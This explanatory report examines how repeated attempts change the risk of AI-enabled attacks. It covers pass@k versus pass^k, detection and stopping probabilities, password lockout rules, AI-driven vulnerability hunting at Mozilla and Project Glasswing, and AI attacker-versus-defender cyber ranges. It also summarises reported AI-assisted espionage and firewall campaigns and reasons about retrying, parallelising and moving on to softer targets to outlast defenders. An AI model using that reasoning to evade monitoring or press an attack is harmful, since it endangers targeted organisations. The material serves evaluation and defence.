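Evaluators have not settled on a standard number of attempts. Wei and colleagues compared earlier reports on cyber capability. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes used ten attempts to test OpenAI's o1. In 2025, OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, for its o3 and o4-mini, calculated from 16 attempts. Anthropic used 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that year. One academic benchmark used three attempts and another used five.

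These choices can produce very different scores for the same model. If *p* is 2% for a task, the chance of at least one success is 18% with ten attempts, 22% with 12 and 45% with 30. Only the o1 report also varied how many turns the model could take within an attempt. None of the reports let the model revise its instructions after a failure or train on its own successes, although Wei and colleagues found that both could improve results.

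Developers have also begun to report costs. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, gives the success rate, the average cost of an attempt and the average cost of a successful attempt for one cyber benchmark. OpenAI's system card update for GPT-5.2 gives the average cost per success on Irregular's exercises. Irregular described these as exceptions, and in March 2026 AISI still found that organisations reported their token, turn and time limits inconsistently.

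AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. If it is still doing so when the test ends, its score is a lower bound on what it can do.

NIST's draft guidance recommends that developers try to get the best performance they can from a model during testing. If an actor could devote more effort or money to this than the evaluator did, developers should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. For cyber tests, the guidance suggests recording or controlling costs to approximate what an actor would pay. It also mentions running several trials and keeping the best result where success can be verified.

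NIST also notes that poor performance on one part of a harmful task can strongly indicate that a model will do badly at the whole task. That inference is weak if the model occasionally succeeds at that part and the actor can easily retry.

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a separate draft on how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models and agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international guide from July, excludes tests of agents because they raise extra questions, including how reliable an agent is from one attempt to the next. It also excludes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Like single-attempt capability tests, refusal tests that send each request only once can understate misuse risk, because a model that usually refuses may comply on another try.

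A useful report gives the number of attempts and successes for each task, the budget for each attempt, and the total cost, including failed attempts. It also describes the verifier and explains whether a real actor would have one and could realistically keep trying. For example, an evaluator might report that a model failed all 100 attempts at a task, with 50 million tokens per attempt and a total cost of $1,000, and that a real actor could repeat the task in private. A reader could work out from these details, but not from a score of 0% alone, that the success rate is probably below 3% and that a success would probably cost at least $330.

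## Why do attackers and defenders need different success rates?

An attacker may need only one success, while a defender may have to stop every attempt. The best-known statement of this difference comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which bombed a hotel in Brighton on 12 October 1984. The National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014) describes the attack as an attempt to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and her Cabinet. Thatcher escaped unhurt, but five people died. The IRA's statement afterwards included the words "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always", as quoted in the republican newspaper Phoblacht's *On This Day, 1984* (2016) and the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*.

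Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops 1,000 in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To keep that chance below 5%, the defence would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 19,500.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Chance that at least one of 1,000 gets through |
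|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% |

These figures don't apply if the defence always stops some methods and never stops others. If it always blocks 999 methods and always misses the thousandth, an attacker who tries each method once is certain to get in, while repeating a blocked method will never work.

### One success or every success

Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry and needs only one success. Defenders need a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. For a single task with a constant success probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ. A system that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

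If every attempt either gets past the defence or fails, the defender's pass^k and the attacker's pass@k add up to 100%. The defence in the example has a 37% chance of stopping all 1,000 attempts, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Rupawalla (2026) measured both kinds of success for four current AI models on *Bank-World*, a set of 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as reconciling accounts and making approved payments. Each model attempted every task eight times. In half the tasks, the agent received a single assignment, and in the other half it also dealt with a simulated bank employee who could answer questions and change the instructions. The table shows how many tasks each model completed in full, out of 25 in each half.

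| Model | Single assignment, at least once | Single assignment, all eight times | With employee, at least once | With employee, all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 19 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 8 | 14 | 5 |

On the single assignments, Gemini 4 Argon completed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but no task all eight times, so its pass@8 was 76% and its pass^8 was zero. The gap was even larger for Grok 4.7 on the tasks with an employee, where it completed 22 at least once and none every time.

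On those same tasks, Grok would have been the better choice for someone who needed one success, and GPT-6.1 Sol for someone who needed success every time. The average success rates, 36.5% for Grok and 42.5% for Sol, don't show this. Grok also played the simulated employee for all four models, which weakens the comparison. In a small check, Sol handled the employee's information and approvals just as correctly, but working with a copy of itself may still have made the tasks easier for Grok.

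To estimate pass^k for smaller values of *k*, Rupawalla used a counterpart of Chen and colleagues' estimator for pass@k. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The chance that *k* attempts all succeed can be estimated as the share of possible groups of *k* recorded attempts that contain only successes. If six of eight attempts succeeded, the estimate is 54% for two attempts and 21% for four. For eight it is zero, because two of the eight failed.

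Averages over tasks can mislead here too, but in the opposite direction. Gemini's average success rate on the single assignments was 38.5%. If every task had been equally hard, its chance of four successes in a row (pass^4) would have been about 2%. The measured figure was 13%, because Gemini was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

### Too unreliable to sell, but useful to an attacker

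A bank can't discard its failures, because each one affects a customer's money. In one Bank-World task, all four models made the error of charging a customer twice for the same fees, which happened in 27 of their 32 combined attempts. In 23 of those, the customer ended up $344.20 short. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet do financial work unsupervised.

An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Let *V* be the value of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the cost of an attempt. An attempt is worth making, on average, if *p* is greater than:

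(*L* + *c*) / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose a bank gains $10 from each task done correctly, loses $344 from each mistake and pays $1 per attempt. It needs a success rate of about 97.5% to break even. An attacker who also pays $1 per attempt, but gains $10,000 from a success and loses nothing more from a failure, breaks even at 0.01%. The attacker could therefore make a large profit with a model that fails 99% of the time, even though the bank would have no use for it.

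The difference comes from how much each side loses when an attempt fails, so it can disappear if those losses change. If a failed attempt would expose an operation worth $100,000, the same attacker needs a success rate of about 91%. A business can use an unreliable model if it checks each result before acting on it. A company's decision that a model isn't ready for customers is therefore poor evidence that the model is harmless, unless the attacker would also lose a lot from a mistake.

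### Weakest links and best shots

When several people share responsibility for security, the result may depend on the worst effort or the best one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer named these cases "weakest link" and "best shot" in 1983. In his weakest-link example, each resident of an island maintains a stretch of the sea wall. If three stretches are three metres high and the fourth is one metre high, the island is safe only from floods below one metre. In his best-shot example, several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves everyone.

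The same distinction separates pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, from pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an intruder can enter a network through any of its 100 computers, and each computer independently has a 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all are secure is only 37%. If 100 researchers each independently have a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a program, and one discovery is enough to get it fixed, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%.

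Hal Varian applied these ideas to the reliability of computer systems in 2004 and added a case where the outcome depends on everyone's total effort. In a weakest-link system, extra effort by the most careful member achieves nothing unless the least careful one also improves. Varian found that the member who gains least from security, relative to its cost to them, sets the level for everyone. Helping a careless supplier may therefore be cheaper for a careful company than strengthening its own systems further.

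In best-shot systems, the problem is instead that everyone may leave the work to somebody else. When many companies depend on the same piece of free software, one good search for flaws would protect them all, but each may decide not to pay for it.

An attack is often a best-shot effort against a weakest-link defence. Attackers need one capable group and one way in, while defenders have to protect every machine. The IRA's slogan describes this situation, but it applies only if a single way in is enough.

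### When the intruder has to be lucky always

Most software has more than one layer of defence. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a separate, restricted process, so an attacker who takes control of one has little access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that attackers usually have to combine several serious flaws to compromise the browser.

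Three mediocre layers of defence, each independently stopping 90% of attempts, together let through only one attempt in 1,000. The protection is much weaker if the attacker can get past one layer, stay there and work on the next. Getting through all three then takes 30 attempts on average, ten for each layer.

A design change can make a method fail every time. Outside researchers had found several ways to escape Firefox's restricted processes using the same kind of weakness. Mozilla changed the design so that this approach no longer worked, rather than fixing each case separately. When its staff later used AI models to search for flaws, they saw the models try this approach many times and fail, so the models' *p* for it may have been zero.

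Even an intruder who gets past every layer has to avoid detection. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich, in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), called this the "intruder's dilemma" because the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder’s presence" to start responding. He also accepted the usual defender's dilemma, since an intruder who compromises one machine can usually reach others. But each new machine gives the defender another chance to notice the intruder.

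The intruder now needs a high pass^k. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's simulation The Last Ones, and each step has a 5% chance of detection. Even if the intruder never makes a mistake, the chance of completing all 32 steps undetected is 0.95³², or 19%. If the intruder has only a 30% chance of completing the steps, the chance of completing them undetected falls to about 6%. Tests on networks without active defenders, such as The Last Ones, do not measure this difficulty.

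A single entry may also be worth very little. A stolen password is useless to someone who needs months of access if its owner changes it the next day. An intruder with a 2% chance of discovery each day has a 16% chance of remaining undetected for 90 days. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argued that intruders generally cannot hide "perfectly, continuously, perpetually", and called it defeatist to believe that detection is futile.

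Detection is unreliable too. If a company's monitoring wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, and the company records a million events a day, its staff receive 1,000 false alarms a day and could easily overlook a real warning. Bejtlich also acknowledged that security teams often can't see enough of the network because other departments own the computers. Even when they detect an intruder, it helps only if someone responds before the intruder has finished. The intruder's dilemma therefore protects organisations that watch closely and react quickly, but gives little protection to those that do neither.

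### Defenders can retry too

A defender can search the same software as an attacker and fix the flaws it finds. Mozilla did this with Firefox in early 2026, when a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, reports that a later search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in version 150.

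Mozilla's search, like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, combined many runs with a strong verifier. Mozilla's earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced too many false reports to be practical. In the newer system, the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, which eliminates most reports that nobody could reproduce.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla doesn't usually build a working attack to check whether a flaw is usable, and instead assumes that any serious one might be, so 271 isn't the number of ways to take over the browser.

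Holley argues that defenders benefit more than attackers when searching for flaws takes less effort. An attacker could always have experts spend months looking for a single flaw, but a defender couldn't do that for every part of a large program. If a model can do the same work with little human effort, the defender can search the whole program. Holley also argues that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws, so defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

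Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each search has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. The defender makes some searches first and fixes every flaw found. An attacker then makes ten searches with the same model.

| Defender's searches | Flaws left on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
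|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 45 | 99% |
| 500 | 0.3 | 3% |

A defender who searches ten times removes nearly all the easy flaws but barely protects the program, because the attacker needs to find only one of the hard ones. If the defender searches 500 times, the attacker will probably find nothing. Defenders can overcome the attacker's advantage, but they may have to search far more than the attacker does. They also have to search before the attacker, and the flaws have to run out eventually.

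Mozilla has not reached that point. In May, its engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. New code can also introduce flaws, so they planned to scan changes as developers made them. Holley acknowledges a risk that software written with AI will become too complex for people to understand, and that flaws could then appear as fast as models find them.

Carlini and colleagues make a similar forecast for software in general. They compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws too, but they became a standard part of defence, and Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI models in the long run. In the short term, they think attackers could gain more than defenders if AI companies release the models carelessly.

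### From finding a flaw to fixing it everywhere

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. After a month, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. In June, Anthropic announced that it would extend the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

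Fixing the flaws has been much slower, particularly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The true average may be longer if this one covers only completed fixes, because the quickest fixes are completed first.

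By 2 November, maintainers had still fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals for flaws of all severities on a public dashboard:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

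Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the possible flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without such a review, so some of those may be false. The count of fixed flaws may be too low, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November because many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found other discrepancies in an earlier version, which listed 421 flaws as fixed when Anthropic's detailed public record listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws.

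The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find some of the same flaws, and attackers might too.

The speed of repair depends partly on who owns the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its own browser within a few months. Companies using another Anthropic tool, which proposes repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Volunteers who receive reports from outside have less time and may have to coordinate the repair with others.

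The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees conditionally with Mozilla's conclusion. He writes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and deliver the fixes to users quickly. He was more sceptical of Glasswing, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. The industry usually waits to publish details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner.

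A released fix protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's count of fixed flaws doesn't show how many people have installed the fixes. Finding a flaw in shared software is a best-shot problem, because one discovery can lead to a fix for everyone. Installing the fix is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can look for whoever is slowest to install it. If 1,000 organisations use a program and half of those still exposed install the fix each week, about 63 are still exposed after four weeks. An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they enter needs only one of them.

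## When does a failed attempt rule out the next one?

A failed attempt rules out the next one if it ends the campaign, for instance by getting the actor arrested. Even a small chance of this on each attempt limits what retries can achieve, however many attempts the actor has the resources to make.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *q*, the stopping probability, it fails in a way that ends the campaign. Otherwise it fails and changes nothing, so the actor's chances are the same as before. If *S* is the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds, then:

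*S* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p*/(*p* + *q*)

If the actor never gives up, every campaign ends in either a success or a stop, and the formula gives the share that end in success. For a *p* of 1%, the results are:

| Stopping probability | Chance of eventual success | Mean attempts before the campaign ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
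| 10% | 9% | 9 |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a failure never rules out another attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success. If each attempt also has a 1% chance (*q*) of failing in a way that rules out any more, 100 attempts give a 43% chance, and further attempts can never raise it above 50%.

### Raising the risk or lowering the success rate

The eventual chance of success depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p*. If both are 1%, the chance is 50%. Lowering both to 0.1% leaves it at 50% but makes the campaign last ten times as long on average.

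If *q* is zero, an actor who can keep trying will eventually succeed at any *p* above zero. A defender who cuts *p* from 1% to 0.01% makes the actor need 10,000 attempts on average instead of 100, which protects well if each attempt costs $1,000 but poorly if each costs a cent. If the defender instead leaves *p* at 1% and raises *q* from zero to 1%, the chance of eventual success falls by half, even for an actor with unlimited money.

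If *q* is above zero, dividing *p* by ten reduces the chance of eventual success as much as multiplying *q* by ten. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 0.1%, either change reduces it from 91% to 50%.

Defenders also need a higher *q* as attackers improve. If a better model raises *p* from 1% to 5% and *q* stays at 10%, the chance of eventual success rises from 9% to 33%. To keep that chance below 5%, *q* has to be more than 19 times *p*. This is impossible once *p* reaches 5%, because even if every failure ended the campaign, the first attempt would still have a 5% chance of success.

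If a test records only successes, evaluators can also misjudge which of two methods is more dangerous. Suppose one method has a *p* of 5% and a *q* of 20%, while a slower one has 1% for both. The first is five times as likely to work on a single attempt, but an actor who can retry has a 20% chance of eventually succeeding with it and a 50% chance with the slower one.

The formula assumes that *p* and *q* stay constant, but either side can change them. Wei and colleagues describe actors who study a target and duplicate its behaviour to practise on. A failure on the copy alerts nobody. If *q* is 10%, practice that raises *p* from 1% to 30% before the first real attempt raises the chance of eventual success from 9% to 75%.

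A defender who learns from failed attempts can lower *p* in the same way. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and halves after each failure because the defender strengthens the system. The actor's chance of ever succeeding is then just under 2%, although no single failure ends the campaign.

### How a failure ends a campaign

A failed attempt can end a campaign in several ways:

- A login system locks the account after too many wrong guesses.
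- A defender notices the attempt and fixes the vulnerability it relied on.
- A company closes the account through which the actor was using its AI model.
- The police arrest the actor.
- The attempt uses up the last of the actor's money.
- An accident injures the person doing the work.

An actor who loses an account may be able to open another, and a fixed vulnerability ends the campaign only if the actor has no other way in. Running out of money depends on how many attempts the actor has made rather than on chance. An actor with money for *k* attempts and no other risk of being stopped has the usual 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of success.

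The same failure can also be more dangerous for one actor than for another. Irregular notes that it is hard to identify who carried out a cyberattack, and that public accusations may matter little to some actors. The threat of arrest therefore adds little to *q* for hackers whose own government protects them. But Irregular adds that a state attacking a particular live system may face legal or political consequences if caught. Such an actor may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts than about a low cost per success.

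A high *q* can deter an actor as well as stop one. If *V* is the value of a success, *L* is what the actor loses when a failure ends the campaign, and *c* is the cost of an attempt, an attempt is worth making on average only if:

*pV* > *qL* + *c*

If *p* is 1%, *q* is 10% and attempts take almost no money or effort, trying is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than ten times what the actor stands to lose. That may deter a criminal who risks prison, but probably not someone who risks only a replaceable account.

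### Noticing an attempt and stopping the actor

Detection ends a campaign only if it leads to a response that stops the actor. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of failing and being noticed, and the defender's response ends the campaign 5% of the time. Then *q* is 20% of 5%, or 1%, and an actor with a *p* of 1% has a 50% chance of eventual success. Doubling the detection rate to 40% reduces that chance to 33%. Keeping detection at 20% but making the response work half the time raises *q* to 10% and reduces the chance of success to 9%.

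A slow response gives the actor more attempts. If an attempt takes a minute and the defender needs an hour to act on the first alert, the actor can make 60 more. At a *p* of 1%, those 60 attempts alone give a 45% chance of at least one success.

A high *q* can be a problem for the defender too. Irregular notes that thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack. A strict response can also stop innocent people, for example when a login system locks out a customer who has forgotten a password.

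### Guessing at a login and guessing at a stolen file

Passwords are a clear example of the difference between limited and unlimited attempts because the attacker's task is the same in both cases. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the current American rules for government logins. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account before the system must disable the password, and agencies may choose a lower limit. Once the password is disabled, the owner has to set up a new way to log in.

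NIST chose 100 as a compromise between a low limit, which would often lock out legitimate users, and a high one, which would give attackers too many guesses. A six-digit code, NIST's example, has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 0.01% chance of including the right one. The limit applies to consecutive failures, and NIST recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in, so the total number of guesses over the life of the account can exceed 100.

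People choose passwords less randomly than a machine chooses codes, so 100 guesses could easily find a common one. NIST therefore also requires systems to reject passwords on a list of common or previously exposed ones. The list needs to cover the passwords an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit. NIST advises against making it much longer, because the limit already prevents the attacker from trying the rest. The list lowers *p* for each guess, and the limit restricts the number of guesses.

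NIST requires fingerprint and face recognition systems to impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt after at most five failures in a row. After at most 50, the system must turn off this way of logging in. The limits are 10 and 100 for systems that can detect fake fingerprints or faces. The delay alone would only slow an attacker, but the final limit prevents further attempts by this method.

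These limits don't apply to an attacker who has stolen the system's password file. A well-designed system stores each password as a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. The attacker can use their own computer to calculate the hash of each guess and compare it with the stolen hashes. The system's owner sees none of these guesses, so *q* is zero for this step.

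Suppose a password is one of a million equally likely possibilities. An attacker with 100 guesses at the login has a 0.01% chance of finding it. With the stolen file, they are certain to find it within a million guesses, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 guesses a second.

Since the defender can no longer limit the number of guesses, NIST requires a hashing method that makes each guess take more computation. If the attacker can make only ten guesses a second, the same million guesses take about 28 hours. The system must also add a random value to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password will almost always have different hashes. NIST further recommends mixing in a secret key, stored separately. An attacker who steals the file but not the key then has practically no chance of succeeding, however many guesses they make.

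### What AI tests show about detection

Many tests of AI cyber capability have left out the risk of a stop. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that it didn't penalize models for actions that would trigger a security alert. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed one of the simulated attacks, could attack a well-defended system. The model's completion rate measured how often it succeeded when *q* was zero.

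AISI did measure detection in a test of its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes how staff used AI models to look for security weaknesses in a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but contained no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150.

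A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced monitoring system caught some of the aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Repetition can therefore make an actor easier to detect even when each attempt alone would look harmless. When it does, *q* rises over a campaign, and the formula with a constant *q* overstates the value of a long series of attempts.

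The case study is about detection rather than response. An organisation with only the basic system would have had no alerts to act on. The advanced system would have produced some, but *q* would still have depended on how quickly staff understood them and whether they removed the agent's access.

AISI promised in April to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reported that AISI was working on tests with active defences. In July, AISI wrote that its simulations still lacked active defenders and alert penalties, and its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no title about results with live defenders. AISI's later simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, but a completion rate alone doesn't show how often detection would end a campaign.

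### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set an AI attacker against AI defenders that could strengthen a simulated network, watch for intruders and respond to them. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, while the defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers.

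The two most complex exercises simulated a company and a pair of linked organisations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Linked organisations | None | 16, including some beyond the original 15 | about 48 h over several sessions |
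| Linked organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Linked organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 6,192 login attempts and blocked the attacker's network address. It also changed users' passwords, but it left the factory passwords on its own monitoring system, and the attacker found the new passwords in that system's records. The defence made the attack take three times as long and almost halved the number of machines lost, but the attacker still gained control of the central system that manages users' accounts.

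The smaller defender detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did on the same network, but it protected no more machines than having no defender. It failed to change passwords that the attacker could use, and it locked itself out of part of the network. A test that scored only detection time would have ranked it far above Opus.

In the other exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 had received 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and contained the attacker within 48 minutes. The attacker kept trying and partly got around the block on its address, but never found a working password. The campaign failed because the defender had made the attacker's *p* very low, not because one failure ended it.

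On two simpler networks, too, the defenders succeeded more by preventing intrusions than by stopping an intruder. With no defender, the attacker captured all six hidden pieces of data on one network and 20 of 30 on the other. A defender on a single machine made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could enter through other machines with the same weakness. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing in an hour. But on the larger network, the defenders achieved this by making every server unreachable, which a working business could hardly accept.

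One defender with control of all 30 machines prevented every loss and cost $1.31 when it used Claude Opus 4.6. Using a separate defender on each machine also prevented every loss, but cost $63.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out some of the defenders' weaker results, such as the company network where the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines despite a defender. In the two complex exercises, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrators' passwords. The researchers ran only one session for each pairing of attacker and defender in those exercises, so the results can't show how often the same defence would work. All the researchers work for either a security company or the company that supplied the two complex exercises.

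Another 2026 paper, *Synthetic APTs*, sets five simulated hacking groups against an AI defender. It measures the time from the attacker's first visible action to the first sign of detection and records which signal revealed the attacker. To estimate *q*, an evaluator would also need to count how often detection ended the campaign.

For example, suppose evaluators make 40 independent attempts on a defended network. Four succeed, the defenders permanently shut out the attacker in 12, and the other 24 fail without lasting consequences. The estimates are 10% for *p* and 30% for *q*, so an actor who keeps trying has an estimated 25% chance of eventual success. Reporting only the 10% success rate would understate the risk from that actor, and using it in the formula for unlimited retries would overstate the risk.

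### Spreading the attempts over many targets

An actor who can move to another target can still succeed despite a high *q* at the first. Suppose *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, but a stop ends only the attempts at the target where it happens. The actor then has a 9% chance of breaching each target. With ten independent targets, the chance of breaching at least one is 61%, and with 30 it is 94%.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign, GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Even a state-sponsored group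 with particular interests could therefore accept failure at most of its targets.

The group's attempts at all 30 organisations depended on access to one company's model. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts involved and introduced measures to flag similar attacks. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that Anthropic also notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. A model provider can end attempts against many targets at once, something a single target usually can't do. But Anthropic acted after some intrusions had succeeded, and the group could try again with another company's model.

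Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) summarises February 2026 findings from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, about a less skilled actor. This Russian-speaking actor had limited technical ability and financial motives, and used several commercial AI services to attack FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic into a network. Between 11 January and 18 February, the actor compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day.

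AWS found that when this actor met strong defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". It concluded that AI had given the actor efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. Good defences protected the organisations that had them, but the actor lost little by leaving and could use the time to attack someone else. Estimating *p* from the 600 successes would require knowing how many devices the actor tried.

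### When one failure warns the other targets

Moving on works less well if a failure at one target helps the others defend themselves. Let *w* be the chance that a stop at one target produces a warning that ends the campaign everywhere. An actor with an unlimited supply of similar targets can replace any target they lose, so only those warnings limit them. Their chance of eventual success is:

*p*/(*p* + *wq*)

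With a *p* of 1% and a *q* of 10%, the chance is 91% if one stop in 100 produces such a warning, 50% if one in ten does, and 9% if every stop does, which is the same chance the actor would have with a single target.

A warning has this effect only if the first target notices the attack and identifies something the actor will reuse, such as an account, a tool or a vulnerability. The target then has to tell the others, and they have to act before the actor reaches them. Whatever the target identifies also has to be hard for the actor to replace. Blocking one network address does little if the actor can use another, but fixing a vulnerability everywhere may end the campaign if the actor has no other way in.

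Warnings can arrive too late if the actor attacks every target at the same time. In the example with ten targets, an actor who tries them one after another has a 9% chance of succeeding at least once if being stopped once immediately protects the remaining targets. An actor who attacks all ten at once, and finishes before any warning arrives, has a 61% chance. AI agents make this easier because an actor can run many copies in parallel, although a provider that monitors all of its accounts may notice the sudden increase in activity.

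The 61% also depends on the targets being independent. If all ten run the same software with the same settings, an attack that fails at one may fail at the others for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the attack works against either all ten or none, the chance of breaching at least one stays at 9% no matter how many the actor tries, but if the attack works, the actor can breach all ten.

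## Does trial and error work when the attempts are physical?

Trial and error can work with physical attempts, but the actor can usually make far fewer than on a computer. Each attempt may take days or weeks, use up materials, injure someone and leave traces that the police can find. A failure may also give little sign of its cause.

### What a physical failure costs

Time alone can rule out a long series of attempts. The table shows how long an actor making one attempt at a time needs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

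| Per-attempt success rate | Attempts needed | At one hour each | At two weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 hours | 13 months |
| 1% | 299 | 12 days | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 months | 115 years |

The actor can shorten the wait by making several attempts at once, but each one needs its own space, equipment and materials, and a larger workshop is harder to hide.

Scarce materials can limit attempts more than time does. An actor with enough for five attempts has a 41% chance of success at a *p* of 10%, and buying more may attract attention. Accidents matter more when success is rare, because the worker is exposed to the danger more often. If each attempt has a 2% chance (*q*) of an accident that ends the campaign, the chance of eventual success is *p*/(*p* + *q*), which is 83% at a *p* of 10% but only 33% at a *p* of 1%.

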